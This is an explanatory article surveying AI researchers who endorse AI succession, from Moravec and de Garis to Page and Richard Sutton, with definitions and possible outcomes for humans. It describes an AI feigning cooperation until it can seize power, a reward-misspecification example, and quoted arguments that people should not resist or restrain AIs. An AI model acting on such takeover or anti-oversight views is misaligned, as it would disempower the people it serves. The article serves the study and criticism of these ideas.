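# AI scientists who publicly endorse AI succession

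## What it means to endorse AI succession

AI succession is the passing of humanity's leading role, and of control over the future, to artificial intelligences. A few well-known AI researchers publicly endorse it. They say that machines more intelligent than people will take over, and that people should accept this or even be glad of it. Many others who take the prospect seriously regard it as a danger to avert. The best-known endorser is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, holds a related view. Earlier researchers, including Hugo de Garis and the roboticist Hans Moravec, wrote about human obsolescence well before the current AI boom. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted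 in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price called support for AI succession a "niche position" with "influential believers".

Public debate about these researchers often conflates two questions. The first is what attitude a researcher takes toward AI succession, since someone can expect it without wanting it. The second is what happens to living people in the future the researcher envisions.

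### The basic terms

Both sides usually picture succession as the work of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for systems that can automate most of the tasks people do, and reports that some experts expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly. One reason to expect this comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that is better than people at all intellectual tasks. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) tracks which later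 publications took up the phrase and shows that it became shared vocabulary in the field.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, a number that scores its results. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to find its way out of a maze. She awards 10 points for reaching the exit and takes off 1 point for every step. At first the robot moves at random. When a run of moves ends in a better score than usual, the program raises its estimate of those moves and makes them more often. After many attempts the robot settles on a six-step route, worth 4 points, over a nine-step route worth 1, although nobody showed it the way. *Learning from experience*, from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton works, describes the approach as learning and planning from "sample experience". In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton says that present AI learns from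 human data and that he expects future AI to learn from experience instead.

The maze also shows how a reward can differ from what its designer wants. If a four-step short cut earns 6 points but smashes a vase, the robot will learn to smash the vase because the programmer never thought to include it in the scoring. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend or value, and the worry is that the same kind of mismatch could occur in a system far more capable than its makers.

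Some supporters of AI succession think it is wrong to align AIs with human values, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). But a person can also want succession because alignment has worked. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

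Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over what happens, with or without extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that people can lose control at one level without losing it at another. For example, people in a town might still choose their work, schools and spouses but have no say over energy, weapons or the settlement of space. They would keep a good deal of control, but not over the decisions that determine the future. Disempowerment is a broader idea than succession, which also requires AIs to take up the role that people have lost. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this loss.

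### Five attitudes

A person may take any of five attitudes to all this:

- predicting succession, which means saying that it will happen, or that it probably will;
- being resigned to it, which means preferring some other future but believing that nothing can now secure one;
- accepting it, which means judging that the outcome would be all right;
- welcoming it, which means judging that it would be good;
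- working to bring it about, which means acting with succession as an aim.

A successionist holds that AI succession would be good or should be accepted. Someone who only predicts it or is resigned to it is not a successionist, though people who quote a single sentence often treat them as one.

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known remark on AI succession is not an endorsement, though it could pass for one out of context. In May 2023, days after news broke that he was leaving Google, Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a conference that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He was describing a possibility rather than making a prediction. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, presents the remark as his worst case, and the rest of the talk supports that reading.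 He said that a takeover would be "bad for all of us" and that people ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it. Digital minds might achieve immortality, he said, "but it's not for us".

Describing AI in evolutionary terms doesn't show that a scientist endorses succession either. In an interview for The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton spoke of a "new stage of evolution" in which digital intelligence replaces biological intelligence, and concluded, "We may be history." He was still warning about AI when he complained to Fortune (2026) that everyone was going for more intelligence. Someone who cared about humanity's future, he said, would place many bets in the hope of developing "better beings". He objected that the present course leads to things that "aren't nice beings towards us", so he was judging the machines by how they would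 treat people, not calling for them to replace us.

In the abstract of his talk, Sutton writes that one can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that in that case people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The first claim is close to what Hinton fears. Only the second endorses succession, and it does not follow from the first without a further premise, because many inevitable things are bad. Judging Sutton's position therefore requires examining his reasons for the second claim.

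Other people are only resigned to AI succession. Teslo describes a conversation with an employee of one of the big AI companies who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. He believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that, once it existed, AI rule was the only possible outcome. He also thought this much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Preferring an outcome to universal death is a very weak form of approval, so it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter.

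A researcher from a major AI company, whom Vox's reporter met after a symposium in New York in September 2025, accepts succession and said that it would be fine if humans did not survive at all. AIs train on human text, so he thought the human spirit would live on in them, and "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it". He did not claim that succession would make the world better. Ginevra Lily Davis comes close to claiming that in her essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo discusses. She proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, and calls humans a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, also went beyond acceptance if the Wall Street Journal's account is right. In an argument with Elon Musk in 2015, he reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next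 step" in cosmic evolution, and "desirable" expresses approval.

Musk is harder to classify. Teslo reads him as having accepted an outcome he once opposed, but she quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological ...", which sounds more like welcoming it. The difference between accepting and welcoming succession is often unclear, and a short social media post is rarely enough to tell which one a person means.

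Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized the New York symposium. He works towards succession on the condition that humanity builds a "worthy successor", an AI to which one would gladly leave the future of life. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, sets a weaker condition. According to Vox, he thinks people should help the universe towards greater intelligence by developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Both men belong in this group because succession is their aim. The employee Teslo describes, who is resigned to succession, does not belong in it because he would prefer a different outcome, although he probably does more than either man to hasten superintelligence by building the systems.

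### What could happen to people

Succession concerns who is in charge, not whether people go on living. The definition allows at least four outcomes: coexistence, merger, peaceful decline and the killing of humans.

Under coexistence, people live on in a world that AIs direct. The version Teslo heard about most in San Francisco is called "handover", in which humanity cedes control to an AI that then looks after it in comfort. Sutton hopes for something less like guardianship. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he proposed "decentralized cooperation", meaning cooperation among parties with different goals and no central authority, as a source of flourishing for humans and AIs alike. How good or bad coexistence would be depends on its terms. Chin and colleagues summarise three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales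 has distinguished. In domination, AIs actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what is worth having; and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Only disenfranchisement is part of succession by definition, and much of the dispute is over whether succession would bring the other two as well.

Merger is succession in which humans join with machines or become them. This could happen through enhancement, such as brain implants, or through uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Transhumanists, who want technology to carry the human species into a new form, tend to favour merger because some version of humanity continues. But a biologist at the New York gathering told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and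 then control both its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of people would make it through.

In the remaining outcomes, AIs replace humanity, and nothing of human minds or bodies need continue. This could happen peacefully if people had fewer children, perhaps because they preferred artificial company, until none were left. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a slow end that is less peaceful in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). Industries are gradually automated until they can sustain an economy with no humans in it, and humanity then dies out; he mentions pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict along the way. A violent replacement could come from an AI that behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough to seize power, one of several routes to extinction that Amadori and colleagues survey. Hinton guessed that such a system might keep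 people around "for a while to keep the power stations running".

(Amadori and colleagues also write of a "replacement doctrine", by which they mean the much milder view that AI will take over a large share of human work while civilisation carries on. Replacement in the sense of this debate goes a good deal further than jobs.)

An endorsement of succession therefore means little until one knows which outcome it covers. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a hostile analysis of how such ideas spread, Kulveit (2025) accuses successionists of exploiting this ambiguity. He argues that they defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to arrive by default are good. Not all successionists do this, since the man who was "okay with it" explicitly meant human extinction, and Faggella's condition rules out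 some successors. Still, Kulveit is right to distinguish these claims, because a person could accept that a wise and reflective humanity might someday choose to hand over and still oppose every handover now in prospect.

### Why researchers draw notice, and where the label came from

Novelists have long imagined machines inheriting the Earth, and few people worried about it. Arthur C. Clarke explored the idea that humanity will give way to something greater in *Childhood's End* in 1953 and argued for it outright on the BBC in 1964, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Mechanical Evolution and Our Successors*. People respond differently when a researcher says similar things, partly because they assume the researcher knows what is technically possible, and partly because of the researcher's influence. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about the culture of Silicon Valley, reports the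 guest's argument that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs affect decisions for the whole of civilisation. The guest also worried that safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

These are good reasons to pay attention, but weaker reasons to defer, because knowing how machines learn does not make anyone an authority on whether their rule would be good. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports Sutton saying that he spends his days programming algorithms and that philosophy is just a hobby. Kulveit also suspects that the view offers emotional relief. Most people who advance AI know the arguments that it is dangerous and want to think well of themselves, so they would welcome a story in which humanity's replacement is a noble achievement.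 That may help explain why the view appeals to some of its supporters, but it is not evidence that the view is false, and Kulveit says he is mostly setting aside the question of whether it is true.

The word "successionist" came from opponents of AI succession. Critch introduced "successionism" in the same 2024 essay, "for lack of a better term", for an attitude that he expected between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity to adopt, with fatal results. Critics and journalists then adopted the word. Vox found that even at Faggella's symposium not everyone accepted it, and some guests called themselves transhumanists or posthumanists, who want descendants that move beyond humanity altogether. Price preferred "cheerful apocalyptics". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that he meant a "third type of person", neither confident that AI will serve human interests nor anxious to halt it. Sutton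 calls AIs our "successors", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, but using that word does not make him part of a movement.

People who use the label also disagree about what it covers. Critch used it to mean accepting machines as a successor species. Vox uses it for the stronger belief that humanity ought to bring about its successor and hand over the world. Kulveit's definition covers any ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. On a loose reading of "inevitable", it would also cover Teslo's unhappy employee.

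## Earlier researchers who welcomed human obsolescence, from Moravec to de Garis

Scientists have expected machines to outgrow people for about as long as there have been electronic computers. The mathematician Alan Turing, who worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good both described a future in which machines might take over, but neither urged people to welcome it. Hans Moravec did so in the 1980s, and much of what people now say in favour of AI succession is already in his books.

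### Turing and Good

In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He argued that they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast that May, he compared this danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which people don't worry about because it would take millions of years. He thought machines would almost certainly overtake us within a thousand years, if at all, and that this was near enough to cause anxiety.

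Turing added that the machines would take control in the way Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler had asked what creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth". He thought it would be the machines and called on people to destroy every one of them. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter. In the novel, a fictional society has banned all advanced machinery as a precaution, according to Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*. Turing's choice of this book suggests that he did not look forward to machines taking control. He was also teasing his audience, and historians disagree about how serious he was. On one reading, he wanted to see self-important intellectuals humbled, which is very different from wanting machines to inherit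 the world.

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that an intelligence explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people, a challenge now known as the alignment problem. His famous later paper on the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), sounds more hopeful. It begins with the claim that humanity's survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". But Good attached a condition that people who quote him usually leave out, which is that the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

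Good, who gave the field its best-known argument for expecting superintelligence, later lost that hope. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes a short autobiography that Good wrote in 1998, when he was receiving an award for his work in computing. Writing about himself in the third person, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

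### Moravec and the children of the mind

Moravec built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. He published *Mind Children* in 1988, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) condenses the book into an article. He starts from the idea that evolution accumulates information. For billions of years that information was stored in DNA and improved only through blind trial and error. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn within a single lifetime, and people began to use language to pass on what they had learned. Moravec expects machines to carry the information next. Once they match human minds, he argues, culture can continue without biology and develop much faster, and the machines, which he calls "our descendents", will design still smarter offspring of their own.

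To estimate when this would happen, Moravec calculated how much computing a brain does, starting from the retina, the best understood part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each delivering some ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. A typical desktop computer of the time had about a millionth of that power. The computing power that a dollar could buy had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so personal computers should achieve the millionfold increase in forty years, or around 2030. Supercomputers would need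 a little over twenty.

The hardware came early, if anything. IBM's ASCI White supercomputer passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2000, but it was no closer to having a mind than its predecessors. The estimate covers only speed, not what programs to run. Moravec knew this and expected the software to come from robotics, where engineers would add abilities a few at a time, much as evolution had done with animals. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes four generations of robots, one per decade from 2000, comparable in power to the brains of reptiles, mammals, primates and humans. By his second book, he had settled on machines reaching human level by 2040 and surpassing us by 2050.

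Others had made forecasts, but Moravec was distinctive in welcoming what he predicted. Moravec (1999) wrote in *Robot* that intelligent machines will grow out of us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, and so "can be viewed as children of our minds". Parents hope that their children will go further than they did, and he thought we should feel the same way about the robots. The argument depends heavily on the robots sharing our goals and values, since parents would take little comfort in being displaced by children who shared none of theirs. Moravec offered no proof that they would, although he did have a plan for making the robots behave. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a New Yorker review of Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) recognised how much Moravec was asking of readers, who would have to redraw the tree of life from the roots up, with machines as one of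 its kingdoms.

#### Transmigration

Moravec wanted to take part in all this. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering wouldn't help enough, because an improved human would still be made of protein, which is fragile away from Earth, and would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. He proposed uploading instead, which he called transmigration, an old word for the passage of a soul into a new body. He had already described the procedure in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986).

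The patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with only the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and picks out a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. It scans the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it, writes a program that models its behavior, and runs the program on a computer beside the patient. Fine connections feed the program the same inputs as the neurons, so that the surgeon and the patient can compare the two. The surgeon then places tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and gives the patient a button that switches from the neurons to the simulation for as long as the patient holds it down. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection to the simulation permanent, removes the neurons, and moves on to the next clump.

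By the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer, although the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one. (In the version that *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes, the surgeon's hand branches again and again until it ends in billions of microscopic fingers, which peel the brain away cell by cell.)

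The gradual pace is meant to persuade, since the patient approves each tiny step and no single step looks like the one at which somebody dies. Moravec did not think the slow version was necessary, because he believed that a person is a pattern and not a particular body, which many philosophers dispute. For "the squeamish" he offered a scan of the whole brain at once, without surgery. He also described a computer worn like glasses that would monitor its owner for decades, learn to imitate them, and take over their life when they died.

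In Moravec's account, the new mind can run a thousand times faster than the old one, copy itself, travel by laser to other planets, and exchange memories with other minds. Because other people's knowledge will often be better than one's own, everyone will keep swapping, until each mind holds mostly other people's experiences. "The very concept of you will become fuzzy," he wrote. Moravec presented transmigration as a way for people to keep up with the machines in person, but by his own account individuals disappear within a few steps, leaving a common stock of memories and skills. The outcome is rather close to replacement, even though the merger starts out very different.

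#### A pension for the human race

Most people would presumably stay as they are, and Moravec described their future in most detail in the 1994 essay. Robots would first take over farming and manufacturing, and people would make a living by entertaining one another. He saw a flaw in this, because the entertainers' customers need wages from the industries that produce food and goods, and robots do not buy entertainment. As the last human workers left those industries, money would accumulate with the owners, and warehouses would fill with goods that nobody else could afford.

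He thought voters would not put up with that for long and would have a simple remedy. The state could tax the robot companies and distribute the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He described the result as a long, comfortable retirement for "the original-model human race", and compared it to living with plumbing as hunter-gatherers in a good climate.

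The robots would get no vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in what he called "disenfranchised bondage", because they could be built to enjoy the role. Companies run by AIs would have the law written into their motives, in the spirit of the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Further clauses would oblige these companies to act together against any that went rogue, and antitrust rules would break up any that grew too large. People could become robots, but they would have to give up their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment, and leave Earth.

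Moravec called the emigrants "Exes", a group that includes former humans and former companies. Blair reports in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that Moravec imagined some of them as giant robotic bushes. In space they would be free of taxes and laws, and would redesign themselves as they pleased. They would also compete, and an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, its matter and useful thoughts put to others' use. Moravec wrote that this might be routine for people who "dally too long on slow Earth" before they leave.

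It is hard to see how the pension could survive this, because it depends on human voters keeping control of companies far cleverer than they are, and on those companies defending Earth against beings in space that grow without limit. Moravec expected machines to continue until they had converted "coarse physical nature", which includes Earth, into thought. He took the safety of ordinary people more seriously than many later successionists have, but his scheme would protect them for a while at most. In the same essay, he wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have transformed itself into something new or produced "a worthy successor", a phrase that would return thirty years later.

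### Minsky's answer

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up the idea in a Scientific American essay, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He pointed out that better health care had greatly raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which stayed at about 115 years. Surgeons could replace hearts and joints, but a patient given a new brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. So people would have to improve the brain piece by piece, adding new parts and replacing old ones until nothing biological remained. In doing so, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines."

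Minsky also thought people needed the upgrade. He cites experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, in which nobody learned and retained more than about two bits of information a second for any length of time. At that rate, a person who studied twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. An artificial mind might think a million times faster than a human, so half a minute would seem as long to it as a year does to us.

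Minsky rejected the question of whether such machines would replace us, because he saw no sense in talking about "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's talk of mind-children, and ended his essay by answering the question in its title with "Yes, but they will be our children." In the subheading that Scientific American ran with the essay, the answer is yes, "as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", so the robots are people who have had themselves rebuilt rather than our offspring. The term "mind-children" covers both, but nearly all of Minsky's argument concerns a person who swaps one part after another. It supports the idea of rebuilt people and tells us little about a machine built from scratch that was never a person.

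Minsky recognized that we would face hard choices about how many mind-children to make, what they should know and who should decide, and he thought no popular system of ethics could settle them. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, he was amazed that at least three-quarters of the people thought human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends wanted to live for centuries more. The majority's view worried him, and he wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. He does not seem to have considered that the scientists might be the unusual ones, or that this mattered if they were to decide for everyone.

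### Weizenbaum's attack

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a colleague of Minsky's, was the harshest critic of these ideas. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He reportedly said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He had fled Nazi Germany with his family as a boy, so he would not have made the comparison lightly.

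Weizenbaum's comparison is unfair as a description of Moravec's intentions. Moravec wanted ordinary people to have a pension and keep the vote, and he never proposed to kill anyone. Even a fair comparison would not refute him, because a dangerous book can still be right about what machines will do. Weizenbaum's point makes more sense as a warning about attitudes. Someone who regards the human body as an obsolete container, and the human species as a stage to get past, has given up one of the ordinary reasons for protecting people who are in the way. Moravec gave this worry some support when he wrote that if the process going on in his head and body survives then he survives, and "the rest is mere jelly."

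Weizenbaum had better arguments in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the book he published in 1976, twelve years before *Mind Children*. He argued there that much of what people know comes from having a human body and a human childhood, and from needing other people. A machine could become very intelligent and its intelligence would still be alien to ours. If he is right, that damages the claim that robots would be our children in any sense worth caring about, because Moravec was counting on them to share our goals and values. It does much less damage to transmigration, since an uploaded mind would remember its childhood. (Weizenbaum might have replied that it would soon drift away from those memories, and Moravec's own account of what happens to uploaded minds would have helped him.)

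Weizenbaum also argued that believing technology is inevitable numbs the conscience, because nobody feels responsible for something that was going to happen anyway. He insisted that there are some things a scientist ought not to do, even if they are possible. Moravec had no real answer to this. He extrapolated a curve, discussed how to make the best of where it led, and barely considered whether people might decide to stop, though Weizenbaum did not show that they could.

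### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis thought that people would try to stop AI from replacing humans, and that billions would die as a result. De Garis, an Australian researcher, spent the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain from neural networks that evolved in special-purpose hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he argued that physics would allow machines with trillions of trillions of times a human's mental capacity. He called them artilects, short for artificial intellects, and expected the question of whether to build them to dominate twenty-first-century politics.

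De Garis forecast two main camps. The Cosmists would want to build artilects and would regard this almost as a religious duty, because they would see humanity as a small step in the development of the universe and refusing to take the next step as a kind of cosmic crime. The Terrans would want to prohibit artilects for good, even if they weren't certain that the machines would kill everyone. They would argue that nobody can predict how something so far above us would treat us, so the only sure way to avoid the risk is never to build it. De Garis also described a third group, who would try to avoid the choice by turning themselves into artilects one component at a time. He didn't think this would calm anyone, because Terrans would find a former human with a vastly enlarged mind as frightening as any other artilect.

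De Garis argued that as household robots became cleverer every year, people would see that artilects were coming, and the Terrans would realise that they could win a war only by striking before the artilects existed. The Cosmists would understand this too and arm themselves in advance. He looked at how death tolls had grown from the wars of the nineteenth century to those of the twentieth, extended the trend to the weapons of the late twenty-first, and arrived at billions of dead, which he called "gigadeath".

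The number deserves little weight because it rests on a handful of wars, and the decades since 1945 do not fit the trend. The division into two camps is also too simple, since it leaves little room for people who want to build such machines later or under strict conditions. But de Garis saw that many people would not consent to a succession and that their refusal would have consequences, a point Moravec and Minsky had largely passed over.

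De Garis was torn about AI succession. He called himself a Cosmist, and the thought of creating something godlike filled him with awe. He went on building artificial brains even though he thought the work might lead to humanity's extermination. But he also thought the Terrans had a good case. He said that he feared for later generations, and he presented his book as a warning so that the public could debate the question before it was too late. One can read his ambivalence as honesty or as a failure to act on his own beliefs. Either way, he admitted the danger more openly than those who promised that our machine children would look after us.

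### Page, Musk and the move into industry

None of these men was in a position to bring about what he described. Larry Page was much closer to it, since Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the leading AI laboratories, in 2014. His argument with Elon Musk the following year took place at a party in California, in front of other guests, among them the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who told the story in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). (The extracts from the Wall Street Journal's essay that Slashdot posted date the conversation to 2017, apparently by confusion with the book.)

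In Tegmark's account, Page thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and that it could do so only in digital form. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds go free and did not try to stop or enslave them, and he worried that exaggerated fear of AI would delay this. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, and Page at one point accused him of being a speciesist, someone who favours his own species merely because it is his own. Page does not seem to have published his own account, so the evidence for his view is what other people remember of a conversation at a party, and one of them, Musk, was arguing against him. Musk co-founded OpenAI in December of that year and has often given the quarrel as one of his reasons.

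Much of what Page reportedly said resembles Moravec's views that evolution continues in machines, minds do not need flesh, and the future is in space. Supporters of succession in the 2020s still compare AIs to children. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes today's techno-utopians as "emissaries" of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil who share their complaint that the body is imperfect and bound to die. According to the Journal's essay, the people it profiles also dislike the human body, which they see as slow, fragile and due for replacement.

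Advocates of AI succession have changed their attitude to controlling machines. Moravec proposed keeping robots in bondage, taxing them, denying them the vote and building the law into their motives. He allowed real freedom only to robots that left the planet. By 2015 Page was arguing that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds at all. This leaves ordinary people in a weaker position than Moravec's plan did, because his controls on robots paid for people's pensions and kept them safe.

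The prospect of personally joining the machines has also receded. Moravec and Minsky both hoped to live on as machines, which makes their enthusiasm easier to understand. But engineers built today's AI systems by training them on data, without copying anyone's brain, and uploading remains as hypothetical as it was in 1986. If machines of this kind took over soon, it would happen before anyone could join them, so someone who welcomes succession now has to do so without expecting to be part of it.

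## Richard Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist now arguing, as Moravec did in the 1980s, that people should be glad to give way to machines. He has made this case publicly for more than ten years, softening his tone but hardly changing his conclusion.

### His work on learning machines

Sutton shared the Turing Award with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor and co-author of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook. A biography from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, credits Sutton with co-developing temporal-difference learning. This method lets a trial-and-error learner improve its estimates before it reaches a final outcome. A robot in a maze, for example, keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out from each square. Whenever a step takes it somewhere better than it expected, it raises the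 estimate for the square it just left. Over many attempts, the higher estimates spread back from the exit to the entrance. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that Gerald Tesauro used this method to build a backgammon program that beat the world's best players.

Many people know Sutton better for "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. He argues that researchers like to build their own knowledge into their programs because it helps at first and is satisfying. But over seventy years, methods that simply use more computing power to search and learn have kept overtaking those programs. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) gives his example of computer vision, where programs that learned how to process images themselves did better than programs that people had designed to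 look for edges.

Sutton thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a dead end because they imitate what people have written and do not keep learning from what happens to them. He wants machines to learn instead from experience, which he defined in a talk in Singapore as "the data you get when you interact with the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. The mind he hopes to design "contains nothing specific to the world" when it starts. The researcher who told Vox that he was at ease with human extinction took comfort from all the human text that AIs absorb, but the successors Sutton hopes for would start with almost none of it.

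### Talks up to 2023

Sutton was lecturing on the future of humanity well before ChatGPT. The Korean-language blogger fishpoint, in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, reproduces a list of his talks that includes "The AI Singularity and Prospects for Digital Immortality", from December 2013. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. Was it "so bad", he asked, "that humans are not the final form of intelligent life"? In a 2016 abstract on fishpoint's list, Sutton wrote that superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well appear "within our lifetimes".

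Sutton was gentler in an April 2022 keynote on Alberta's goals, given at AI Week in Alberta. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he urged the province to concentrate on understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. The words "or become" allow for people to be among those beings. He said success would change people's "sense of life and death" and be as significant as the rise of human life on Earth. Amii, which employs Sutton as its chief scientific adviser, billed the talk as provocative.

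A year later, the public had become more alarmed about AI. Hinton had just left Google, and there were calls to pause AI research. Between 26 May and 7 July 2023, Sutton gave three talks that challenged that alarm.

The first was in Edmonton, at Amii's annual conference, Upper Bound. The blogger fishpoint summarized it sympathetically in a post about coexistence with AI. According to that summary, Sutton traced the fear of AI to the history of encounters between tribes, in which the stronger side often enslaved or slaughtered the weaker. He said people expect the same from a more intelligent machine, and so conclude that they must control it for humanity's exclusive benefit. Sutton disagreed, and predicted that AI would make the world more interesting, abundant and dynamic.

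In Toronto on 21 June, Sutton shared a stage with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Gillian Hadfield, the director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which hosted the event. He thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and said that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. (He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which he did not propose to set free.)

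Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of this. He objected to equating intelligence with dominance, which he considered a patriarchal view, and said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is a strange claim, since humans have wiped out many species, unless he meant only deliberate extermination. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The speakers also agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable.

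The third talk, "AI Succession", was a keynote for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and it made Sutton notorious among people who worry about AI. Jacobin quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The second phrase matters more because it is a recommendation. The first comes from *Robot*, where Moravec added that the prospect alarmed him less than it did many people because intelligent machines would be our progeny, and concluded that we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Sutton was repeating Moravec's words, so they are better evidence that he agrees with Moravec than of how he would put the point himself.

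Sutton stood by his view when Jacobin's reporter asked him about it. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said. He thought the "light of humanity", meaning our understanding, intelligence and consciousness, could "go on without meat humans". His views also reached people outside the conferences through social media. David A. Price, who later wrote the Wall Street Journal essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics", first came across Sutton's views in a retweeted post in which Sutton asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it became smarter.

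### From the Turing Award to Oak Lab

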